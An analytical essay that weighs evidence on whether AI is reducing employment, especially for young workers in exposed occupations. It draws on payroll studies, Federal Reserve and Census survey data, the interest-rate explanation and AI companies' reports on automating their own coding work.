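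Jobs classed as "most exposed" to AI may not be very exposed. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, used Anthropic's measure to sort jobs and vacancies by exposure and found that exposure remained limited in both. Many studies divide occupations into fifths by exposure, so the top fifth may include jobs in which AI does little. Including those jobs would make any real effect on heavily exposed jobs look smaller.

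### Other evidence on jobs

The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks the occupational mix, which is the share of all workers in each occupation. One measure of change in the mix is the percentage of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the old one. If an economy goes from 50% clerks, 30% nurses and 20% builders to 45%, 34% and 21%, 5% of workers would have to switch. This measure doesn't require deciding in advance which jobs AI threatens, although the Budget Lab also compares its results with exposure scores.

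The lab's first study covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. Its researchers describe a broadly stable labour market in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, with no sign of the fall in at-risk jobs that large-scale automation would have caused. A 2026 update reached a similar conclusion. According to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*, published in June, AI use had no connection with changes in employment or unemployment. The mix of jobs had changed somewhat faster than in the months after computers and the internet arrived, but along similar lines.

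This is good evidence against a sudden upheaval, and it fits Schickling's idea of an ATM phase. But it would not show some kinds of damage. The mix of jobs would stay the same if every occupation shrank by 5%, or if employers replaced young accountants with older ones. The comparison with computers is reassuring only about the pace of change so far, because computers kept changing the mix for decades.

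Findings on unemployment conflict. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, used the CPS to divide occupations into fifths by the Felten index. Unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 in the most exposed fifth and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. But *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), published by the Cleveland Fed in November, found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers.

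Different exposure measures and end dates may account for this. The starting rates also matter, because unemployment is usually lower in office jobs than in manual ones. If unemployment rose from 2% to 2.77% in one group and from 5% to 5.85% in another (the starting rates are invented), the second group would have the larger rise in percentage points, but its rate would have grown by only 17%, compared with 38% in the first.

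Kaymak attributes the rise to workers in exposed occupations taking longer to find new jobs once unemployed. They were not leaving their jobs any faster than before. Schickling cites low layoffs as reassurance, but the job market for exposed workers can worsen even when layoffs are low. Studies like Kaymak's also usually classify unemployed people by their last job, so they leave out graduates still looking for their first.

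Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, find the same slowdown by another method. They combined the CPS with JOLTS, the government's survey of job openings and turnover, and grouped workers by AI exposure and AI adoption. Since language models arrived, the rates of finding jobs and switching employers have fallen more for workers who score high on both measures than for others. Workers in this group have also become noticeably more likely to change what they do within the same job. This last result is some of the most direct support for Schickling's view that AI is still in its ATM phase.

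The Stanford payroll study found that employment had grown by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6% on average. In July, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, sees no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. On total employment, most of this evidence supports Schickling's cautious claim that there have been no widespread declines. It gives much less support to Vanguard's stronger claim that exposed occupations are doing better than others.

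### The labour market in November 2026

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, though economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The Labor Department published the figures on December 4 and lowered its earlier counts for September and October by a combined 78,000 jobs. Unemployment was 4.0%, slightly lower than in October. The job count and the unemployment rate come from separate surveys, and unemployment can fall without any new jobs if fewer people are looking for work.

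Neither the number of jobs lost nor the low unemployment rate is precise enough to show whether AI had begun to replace workers. Suppose highly exposed occupations contained 30 million of the country's roughly 160 million jobs, and AI eliminated 2% of those 30 million in a year. That would be 600,000 jobs, or 50,000 a month, not much more than the average revision of 39,000 to each of the two previous months. If half of those workers quickly found other work, the rest would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the unemployment rate.

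Ordinary changes in the economy could easily hide an effect of that size. Berger (2026) calculated in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (September)* that unemployment fell by 0.27 points in the year to September 2026. It might have fallen further without AI, but we can't tell from the total. A weak month isn't good evidence of an AI effect either, because higher interest rates, energy prices and inflation were all threatening the job market that autumn. Federal job cuts and restrictive immigration policy had also affected hiring in 2025.

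AI can add to employment totals and reduce them at the same time. Building data centres creates work for electricians and construction crews, while software reduces the need for clerks. Employers unsure what AI will soon be able to do may also delay hiring, even though AI has not taken over any of the work.

Vanguard argued in 2025 that if AI were causing widespread job cuts, they would appear in overall labour-market trends. This is right for very large losses. If AI had eliminated 10% of those 30 million jobs in a year, three million people would have lost their jobs, too many for any plausible revision to the data to erase. The November figures are therefore evidence against the most extreme claims about AI's effect so far, but they are nearly useless for distinguishing a small effect from none.

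In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, Berger calls such aggregate figures "poor barometers for AI's impact" and judges the average effect so far to be very small. He makes an exception for software development, where AI has significantly changed how people work. But software developers' share of American employment rose over the past year.

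## Is the hiring slowdown concentrated in AI-exposed jobs?

The rest of Schickling's fourth premise is that layoffs are low and that the hiring slowdown extends well beyond AI-exposed occupations. If hiring is weak everywhere, the likely causes are those that affect the whole economy, such as interest rates. Hiring is weak almost everywhere, but *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), finds that among workers in their early twenties it has fallen much further in exposed occupations than in others.

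The paper's first version came out in August 2025. The latest revision, with payroll data up to June 2026, came out four days after Fortune ran Schickling's column. He could not have used the new figures, but earlier versions had already reported the same pattern.

### What the payroll records cover

ADP runs the payrolls of American firms that employ more than 26 million people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow a fixed set of these firms every month from January 2021 and count only full-time workers. This keeps changes in ADP's client list from looking like changes in employment, but it leaves out start-ups and firms that closed. The sample over-represents large firms and manufacturers and under-represents shops and restaurants. About 30% of the records lack a job title, which the researchers fill in from the same worker's other records where they can.

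They rank occupations by AI exposure, mainly using the ratings from "GPTs are GPTs", and divide them into fifths. The fifths contain similar numbers of occupations but very different numbers of workers. In the monthly update of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's study, the most exposed fifth has 38.3% of the workers and the least exposed has 6.4%.

These ratings describe what language models could do. Anthropic reports that, by these ratings, such models could be used for 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, a larger share than people actually use its model Claude for. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also use Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do. They get similar results with five other exposure measures. By those measures, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 10% to 13% in the most exposed fifth.

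### How the authors reach 19%

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as six facts. The first, that they see no widespread job displacement from AI, supports Schickling. The second, their main result, is that between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three fifths.

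An exposed occupation that started with 100 young workers would now have 89. If it had kept pace with less exposed occupations, it would have 110, so the shortfall is 19%. The third fact is that this shortfall has grown, from 15% in July 2025.

The headline figures in the earlier versions, 13% and then 16%, came from a regression that adjusted for changes at each firm. Treating 13%, 16% and 19% as a trend would mix two measures and exaggerate how fast the gap has grown.

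The 19% shortfall is also easy to mistake for a fall in employment. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary for general readers, gives the 11% fall in the more exposed occupations and the 10% rise in the less exposed ones only in a footnote. If employment in the less exposed occupations had stayed flat, the shortfall would have been only 11%.

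Some of the growth in less exposed occupations may come from young people who would otherwise have gone into exposed ones. Of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, about 57 were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and 43 were in the rest. By June 2026, the two groups had about 51 and 47. If the four extra workers in less exposed jobs had wanted exposed ones, the measure would count them twice, first as missing from exposed jobs and then as part of the growth in less exposed jobs that it uses for comparison.

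Switching between occupations can't explain everything, though. The total number of young workers in the sample fell by 1.9%, while every older age group grew, by as much as 11% for those aged 35 to 40. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations also rose, by about 10%, so whatever is holding back young workers there has largely not affected older ones.

A fall like this can go unnoticed in an occupation's total employment because so few workers are aged 22 to 25. They made up 7.4% of employment in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's sample in November 2022. At that share, an occupation with 100,000 workers would have 7,400 in this age group.

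| | Start | Change | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 to 25 | 7,400 | −11% | 6,586 |
| All other ages | 92,600 | +5% | 97,230 |
| Whole occupation | 100,000 | +3.8% | 103,816 |

If the number of young workers had also grown by 5%, the occupation would have grown by 5% instead of 3.8%. A researcher looking only at the total would see a healthy occupation growing a little slowly. So even if exposed occupations have held up overall, people trying to enter them could still face a serious problem.

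### Fewer hires, not more departures

The fourth fact is that the gap among young workers opened mainly because employers hired fewer of them, rather than because more left. Since 2022, hiring and separation rates (the shares of workers who join and leave their employers) have fallen at every age and level of exposure. For young workers, separation rates fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, so departures can't explain the gap. The difference in hiring rates appeared after 2022.

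Atkinson and Yamco (2026) give a similar explanation in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, published by the Dallas Fed. They attribute lower youth employment in exposed occupations mainly to fewer people moving directly from outside the workforce into a job, rather than to layoffs or slower job-finding among the unemployed. A student who stays at university because they can't find a first job doesn't add to the layoff figures or the unemployment rate.

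Schickling is therefore right that layoffs are low and hiring is broadly weak, but neither fact is much evidence against an AI effect on entry-level jobs. Low layoffs also don't show which of his two phases we are in. Banks probably cut most teller jobs by not replacing people who left, so layoffs could have been low throughout the mobile banking phase too.

A separation rate also combines quits and dismissals, so it could fall even if layoffs rose. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a California study that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers exposed to AI. Companies have also blamed AI for some layoffs, but their explanations are a different kind of evidence from a count of who lost work.

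The monthly update partly supports Schickling's view that the slowdown is broad. Employment of young women in the *least* exposed fifth of occupations had grown by an average of 1.3% a year since ChatGPT's release, but it fell by 3.6% in the latest year. Employment of young men in the same occupations still grew by 1.1%. In the most exposed fifth, employment fell by 5.4% for young women and 3.1% for young men. Something other than direct exposure to AI seems to be hurting young women's employment, although exposed jobs are still doing worse.

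Government records linking workers to employers show a similar pattern. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used them to compare combinations of industry and state, such as finance in Ohio. In the most exposed fifth of these combinations, hiring of 22- to 24-year-olds dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release. Their employment fell by 12% over the next ten quarters, after statistical adjustment, mainly because of the drop in hiring. This makes it less likely that the Stanford result is a quirk of ADP's clients. But Tucker's exposure measure is coarser, because a receptionist and a software developer in the same industry and state get the same score. The immediate drop is also hard to attribute to AI, since few employers could have reorganised around a chatbot within weeks.

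### Automating work or helping with it

Anthropic classifies each use of Claude as either automating a task or helping a person do it. The fifth fact is that young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks, but was flat or rising in those where they mostly use it for help.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by comparing occupations on automation, augmentation and overall use at the same time. In occupations one standard deviation higher on automation (roughly a typical difference between occupations), employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew about 10 percentage points less. The difference was about 4 points for ages 26 to 30 and close to zero for workers over 40. More augmentation was associated with slightly higher growth for workers over 40.

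They regard this as their most direct evidence about the mechanism. High interest rates don't easily explain why 23-year-olds would be hurt specifically in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude. The result also casts some doubt on Schickling's third premise, that automating isolated tasks seldom eliminates many jobs. The losses are small in the economy as a whole, but they appear where AI takes over tasks, and many of the firms had presumably not yet redesigned their work.

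One possible reason for the age difference is that language models are good at what Brynjolfsson and colleagues call codified knowledge, the kind people learn from textbooks and written procedures. New graduates have a lot of it but little experience. Older workers also have tacit knowledge gained through practice, such as knowing which client will complain. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, but the relationship was not statistically significant after adjusting for education. Experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, and this result held after the same adjustment.

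The sixth fact is that employers have adjusted the number of young workers more than their base pay. Starting pay for young hires has no obvious relationship with exposure, whereas Azar and colleagues found lower starting wages. Among people who stayed with the same employer, pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs at all ages. Base pay excludes bonuses and company shares, which are largest in some of the most exposed occupations, so these figures would miss any cuts to them.

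### Education, the pandemic and remote work

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their estimates descriptive, not causal. Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, including how many graduates they employ, and any of these differences could have affected hiring after 2022. The table shows how adjusting for some of these differences changes the gap for 22- to 25-year-olds. It compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, at firms in the data since 2018, so the numbers differ slightly from the headline 19%. The margins of error are calculated from the published standard errors.

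| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, percentage points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | ±8 |
| Suitability for remote work | −17.3 | ±8 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15.2 | ±9 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | ±10 |
| Interest rates, advertised remote work and degrees | −8.0 | ±11 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, and the remaining estimate is too imprecise to be statistically significant at the usual level. In the larger set of firms, those in the data since 2021, the same adjustment shrinks the gap from 19.3 points to 5.9.

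How much this matters depends on why education makes a difference. If the pandemic left new graduates less well prepared, or something other than AI reduced demand for them, the unadjusted figure attributes to AI a decline it did not cause. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, the share of graduates is partly a measure of exposure to AI, and adjusting for it removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the adjusted and unadjusted estimates as the ends of a range.

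They also looked separately at occupations with many and few graduates. Where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment has declined overall, with only small differences by AI exposure. That looks like the broad slowdown Schickling describes. Where fewer than 30% have degrees, the least exposed occupations grew and the most exposed shrank, and a gap is visible for workers up to age 30. A slump in demand for graduates can't easily explain this pattern.

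Early in the pandemic, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose relative to the least exposed, gaining about 13 percentage points by mid-2020. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. Roughly the first 13 points of the fall reversed the pandemic boom, and by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, exposed occupations were back to about their relative position of 2018 and 2019. The other 17 points came afterwards. A return to normal should have stopped at that point, so the end of the boom is a poor explanation for the whole decline. It may still have contributed, since firms that had hired too many people could have kept hiring low for some time.

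Remote work is another possible explanation, because managers may find it harder to train beginners who are not in the office. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts, and found that the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring became much weaker once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to repeat their method with payroll data and still found a link. They also found the gap in occupations that people can't do from home, including some quite exposed ones such as bank tellers.

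### Is the gap as large outside ADP's clients?

The American Community Survey (ACS), a large government household survey, shows a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by 13.2 percentage points in the ADP sample but by only 2.2 points in the ACS. The ACS estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The monthly CPS is too small to show which estimate is right.

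The two sources give similar results in professional, information and financial services, where the gap is 23.1 points in ADP's records and 21.3 in the ACS. They differ most in education, health care and public administration. There, young workers in exposed occupations did slightly worse than those in less exposed ones in the ADP sample, but much better in the ACS.

Some of the disagreement arises because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey to match the population. Without weights, the overall ACS gap rises from 2.2 to 4.7 points, still far below ADP's figure. Young people may also have moved to employers outside the ADP sample, such as new companies. The 19% shortfall is therefore a poor estimate for the whole country, though a similar shortfall seems plausible in the office industries where people use AI most.

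### The interest-rate explanation

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) give the most developed rival explanation in *Looking for the Ladder*. Both work for Google, which sells AI and so has an interest in the answer, but their argument depends on dates that anyone can check.

In March 2022 the Federal Reserve began its fastest series of interest-rate rises in forty years. Job adverts in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked that March and April, then fell sharply for the rest of the year. ChatGPT was not released until the end of November. Almost half of the eventual fall in young people's employment in software and customer service had happened by June 2023. By then, firms had been able to build OpenAI's chatbot technology into their own software for only three months, and the business version of ChatGPT was not yet on sale.

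Iscenko and Curto Millet think exposed occupations suffered most because they are concentrated in industries that are especially sensitive to borrowing costs and economic uncertainty. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance, and professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. They also point out that adverts for exposed occupations fell more in early 2020, when AI could not have been the reason. But ADP's records show that hiring fell less in exposed jobs during the pandemic, so adverts and hires evidently do not always move together.

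They explain the age pattern with arithmetic. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers of every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year. Everyone gets a year older, so there are no 22-year-olds, and the group aged 22 to 25 has shrunk from 400 to 300. A group aged 35 to 40 stays the same size because the 34-year-olds move into it. A hiring freeze across all ages can therefore look like a 25% cut in jobs for the young.

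Adverts for junior and senior positions in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, whereas we would expect junior ones to fall faster if AI were replacing beginners. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026), a study of 9.4 million adverts, finds that senior jobs adjusted first. But it dates the shift in hiring away from exposed jobs to after the third quarter of 2023, well after the first interest-rate rises and about when AI tools for businesses arrived.

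Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in February in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. They used another team's estimates of how employment in each occupation responds to interest rates, and found that AI-exposed occupations are on average *less* sensitive. Construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing but has little exposure to AI. Adjusting for interest rates therefore barely changes the gap in the table above. The test is weaker than it looks because the estimates come from rate changes before 2020 and mostly capture effects on goods-producing industries, so they may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected office work.

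In their reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also concede part of the argument about timing, accepting that other factors probably caused at least some of the fall before 2024. When they compare workers at the same firm in the same month, which removes anything that affects all of a firm's staff equally, the decline for exposed young workers becomes statistically significant only in 2024. In the August revision, these within-firm estimates still point in the same direction but have become more sensitive to how the researchers process the data.

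Their other argument is that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. This isn't decisive, because the number of young workers responds slowly to a change in hiring. Suppose an occupation hires 100 people aged 22 each year and all of them stay. It has 400 workers aged 22 to 25. If hiring drops to 80 and stays there, the group shrinks by 20 a year for four years, to 320. A single drop in 2022 could therefore have kept the gap growing into 2026. But real workers change jobs often, which would make the decline faster, and hiring would have had to stay low even after interest rates began to fall. If the gap is still widening in 2027, it will be very hard to attribute that to an old interest-rate shock.

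The age arithmetic has a similar weakness. It can explain why a hiring freeze shrinks the youngest group, but it can explain the gap between occupations only if the freeze was steeper in exposed ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where beginners' ages differ less between exposed and less exposed occupations.

Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom probably explain much of the fall in 2022 and early 2023. AI is a more likely cause of the widening since 2024, because businesses were using it by then and the losses are concentrated in jobs where it automates tasks. Nobody has yet separated these effects well enough to measure AI's share.

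### White-collar jobs and new graduates in 2026

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* jointly with RAISE US, which Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, helped to found. According to Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), the report estimates that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept to its 2005–2019 trend. The report attributes the shortfall to reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

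White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. The other 800,000 of those 1.5 million jobs are ones that would have been added if the earlier trend had continued. The size of the shortfall therefore depends on whether that trend would have continued without AI. The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring may explain part of the shortfall.

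The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period, which is still a problem for Schickling's argument. Employers may be hiring cautiously everywhere, but the net losses are in white-collar work. White-collar work is not the same category as AI-exposed occupations, which may be why Vanguard found growth in its exposed group during some of the same years.

The report's evidence on entry-level jobs is more modest. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job adverts in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while it hardly changed in the broader economy. If entry-level jobs normally made up 20% of an industry's adverts, a proportional fall of that size would reduce their share to between 18.4% and 19.4%. Iscenko and Curto Millet's data end in August 2025, so the entry-level share may have started to fall after that.

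Unemployment data for new graduates are more reassuring. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined CPS data for June, July and August 2026 because they thought this might be the first summer with enough AI in workplaces to show an effect. Recent graduates' unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not increase significantly either.

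This is good evidence against a sudden crisis for graduates in 2026, but weaker evidence against a gradual decline since 2022, which would already have affected the earlier summers. Graduates can also avoid unemployment by taking jobs in less exposed occupations, and the growth of young people's employment in those occupations suggests that some have.

Anthropic's researchers also found a decline in hiring, although the company's head of economics sees no significant effect on the labour market as a whole. The researchers estimate that the rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds find jobs in exposed occupations has dropped by 14% compared with 2022, with no similar drop for older workers, according to the Australian site Switzer. The estimate is only just statistically significant. The young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their existing jobs, found work in other occupations or returned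 to study.

Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) summarises figures that Anthropic published about its own staff in October 2026. Since early 2025, juniors had fallen from 27% to 9% of its technical hires and from 21% to 14% of its technical staff. Anthropic tripled in size over the period, so these shares could fall without any drop in the number of juniors it hired. If it had gone from 100 technical hires a year to 300, it would have hired 27 juniors in both years. But its job adverts for juniors have also fallen, particularly sharply since December 2025, which suggests that the company wants fewer juniors even as it grows.

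## Are firms reorganising work around AI?

Schickling defines his two phases by how firms work, but nearly all his evidence about the present phase concerns how many people they employ. Employment is only an indirect measure of reorganisation, because a firm can reorganise heavily while it grows, or cut staff for reasons unrelated to AI. He expects serious disruption to require "a deeper reconfiguration of business processes, organizational structures, and customer interactions", and we can look for those changes directly.

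### Four signs

| Sign | In retail banking | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| A step of work disappears instead of speeding up | Customers stopped asking tellers for their balance | Nobody sorts incoming requests, because an AI agent resolves them as they arrive |
| Firms rebuild teams around the technology | Banks closed branches and built digital departments | One person directs several AI agents where a team used to work |
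| Customers bypass the service | Customers paid bills from their phones | A shop owner asks a chatbot for a translation instead of hiring a translator |
| Experienced staff shrink along with juniors | The whole occupation of teller shrank | Firms stop replacing senior staff who leave |

Schickling doesn't mention experienced staff. A fall in their numbers would suggest that firms need fewer people at every level, not just fewer beginners. In the Stanford payroll data, employment of older workers in exposed occupations has instead grown. But if firms cut jobs as banks did, by not replacing people who leave, experienced staff could keep their jobs for years after the work has changed.

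### Software at the AI companies

The clearest signs of reorganisation come from the companies that make AI. Anthropic disclosed before its stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news item. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line.

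These two figures are hard to reconcile. If people still wrote 10% of 45 times the old output, each engineer would be writing 4.5 times as much code by hand as in 2024. If the amount of handwritten code had stayed the same, Claude's share would be about 98%. Either the true share is well above 90%, or the two figures count different things. The headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) is also broader than the disclosure, which covers one month's contributions and not all the code behind Claude. The amount of useful software has surely not grown 45-fold along with the code.

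On a strict definition, this is task automation on a huge scale, because the task of writing code still exists. The reorganisation is in the engineers' jobs, which now consist largely of deciding what Claude should do and checking the result. Anthropic also estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind that estimate, so the rise from under 1% in February is probably more informative than the level.

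OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, gives a comparable account of the company's own researchers. In October the company's agents finished, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

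That unevenness slows reorganisation, because a firm can only remove people from a process if the AI can also do all the neighbouring steps. If a job needed one task of each kind, and success at one didn't affect success at the other, the agents would complete the job unaided about 20% of the time (0.79 × 0.25). Somebody would have to stay involved in the other 80%.

OpenAI has also dropped a small step from its work. Fortune (2026) reported in September that several OpenAI teams had stopped holding office hours to troubleshoot researchers' problems, because agents now handle much of that work. People still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. They also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

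AI companies are unusual employers. They know the tools better than anyone, get them first, and have a commercial interest in showing how much the tools can do. They can also afford to use them on a scale that few other firms would consider. By Udinmwen's account, some researchers run up $23,000 a day in agent use. Anthropic tripled in size while Claude was taking over its coding, but a company with slower-growing sales would have had no reason to expand like that.

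This way of working is spreading, though. Anthropic reports that the proportion of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025. Users of its coding tool, Claude Code, now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, or half a working week, though they are presumably keener than the average programmer.

### What happened to developers' jobs

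Berger found that software developers' share of American employment rose over the year to October 2026, although we might expect fewer developers if AI writes most of the code. The job losses in software have been among young workers.

The most detailed evidence from individual firms is also fairly encouraging. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) linked payments to AI vendors with employees' online career profiles at 21,559 American firms. The payment data came from Ramp, which processes company card and bill payments. A firm counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three consecutive months, and the third of adopters that spent the most per employee counted as heavy users. The researchers compared heavy users with firms that would later become heavy users but had not yet started.

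Over the first two years, headcount at the heavy users was 10.2% higher than expected from the comparison, and entry-level headcount was 12.0% higher. Engineering, sales, administration and customer service all grew. Light users showed no detectable change.

This does not fit well with the idea that firms buy AI to cut staff, but it is weaker evidence that AI creates jobs. A start-up that has just raised money will often hire people and buy software within the same few months. Comparing it with later adopters helps only if those firms were at a similar stage of growth. Kharazian and colleagues acknowledge that adopters were already larger, more technical and faster-growing, and that the gains were concentrated in the information sector.

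A firm can also grow by taking customers from a rival. For example, a heavy AI user might grow from 100 employees to 110 this way while its competitor shrinks from 100 to 85. The heavy user would look successful, even though the two firms together had lost five jobs.

### What ordinary businesses report

The US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which includes questions about AI, to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives the latest national figure: 24.6% of businesses used AI between September 21 and October 4, 2026, up from 17.3% the previous November. Willison (2026) averaged the six latest surveys in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* and found a rate of 40.7% among businesses with 250 or more employees.

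Older figures from the survey are not comparable with newer ones. Until November 2025, the question covered only AI used in "producing goods or services". The bureau then widened it to any business function. The wording changed again on October 19, 2026, because an executive order now requires the bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence". Willison hopes this won't confuse the businesses that answer.

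Other surveys find far more AI use. A Federal Reserve (2026) comparison sets the Census figure of 18% for December 2025 against 78% from a survey of executives the month before. Part of the difference arises because the Census figure counts every firm equally, while the executive survey weights firms by their number of employees. If nine firms have ten employees each and a tenth has 910, and only the big one uses AI, then 10% of firms use it but 91% of people work at a firm that does. Weighting the Census figure by employees raises it only to 32%, however. The wording of the questions and the choice of respondents probably account for much of the remaining difference.

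Adoption rates don't show whether firms have changed how they work, but the bureau also ran a longer set of AI questions from November 2025 to February 2026. These covered 15 business functions, as well as training, new investment and changes to workflows (Grundy and Breaux, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*). The answers are the best direct test of Schickling's claim outside the technology industry.

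Survey data on how firms use AI strongly support Schickling's argument. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 64% of firms using AI had changed nothing about their business to use it, while 15% had built new workflows. Since only about 18% of firms were using AI, fewer than 3% of American businesses had built new workflows for it. Among firms using AI, 2.3% said it had increased their total employment over the previous six months, 2.0% said it had reduced employment and 95.7% reported no change.

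*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 66% of firms use AI only to augment tasks, and 91% use it to augment tasks with or without other effects. Yet Tabarrok reports that only 44% of users say it enhanced work an employee already does. The numbers are consistent if the higher percentages leave out users who reported no effect on tasks. In that case, roughly half of users reported no effect, and about a third used AI only for augmentation.

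Only 10% of firms using AI said it had taken over a task from an employee, and 71% of these said it had taken over just a small number of tasks. The share of this group saying "a large number" rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years, but those firms are still only about one in 800 American businesses.

The survey also bears on Schickling's general rule that reorganisation eliminates more jobs than task automation. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms were more likely to report cutting jobs because of AI if they had spread it across more business functions or invested more in changing their operations. Firms whose employees used AI for more tasks were no more likely to do so, after allowing for those other differences. This is only a correlation, and the firms that use AI most widely also do better commercially. But Schickling's rule predicts this pattern, which is more worrying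 for the future than the low average suggests.

The survey has limits. Only about 10% of businesses responded, though that came to 117,000. A firm that hired nobody but would have hired five people without AI could truthfully report that its total employment had not changed. The questions on workflows are nearly a year old, and the share of businesses using AI has risen by about two-fifths since they were first asked.

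Executives elsewhere give similar answers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. Over the next three, the executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%. These forecasts imply that firms won't sell enough extra to keep all their workers busy, whereas Bessen's explanation of stable teller employment depends on sales growing that much.

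### How employers have rewritten jobs

Job adverts show changes that an employer might not think to report in a survey. Wang and colleagues took a 5% sample of American adverts from January 2021 to June 2025, drawn separately from each combination of occupation, industry and seniority. They used one language model to list three to ten tasks from each advert, and another to assess whether current AI could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering quality.

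Each advert's exposure score is the share of such tasks in it, with extra weight for specialised ones. Most studies give each occupation a single fixed score, so they can't detect when an employer keeps hiring accountants but asks them to do different work.

Average exposure can fall because employers advertise fewer of the exposed jobs or because they change what those jobs involve. In an invented example, half of all adverts are for analysts, with an exposure of 0.8, and half are for nurses, with 0.2, so the average is 0.5. Later, only 40% are for analysts, whose exposure has dropped to 0.7, and the average is 0.4. The smaller share of analyst adverts alone would have lowered the average by 0.06, and the drop in analysts' exposure alone would have lowered it by 0.05. These add up to 0.11 instead of 0.10 because the drop in exposure applies to only 40% of adverts, not the original 50%. The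 method reports the 0.01 difference separately.

Wang and colleagues attribute 52% of the fall in average exposure from the third quarter of 2023 onwards to a changed mix of jobs, 39.5% to rewritten jobs and the rest to a combination of the two. For senior positions, the changed mix accounted for 70.8% of the fall. For junior positions, both the mix of jobs and the jobs themselves changed.

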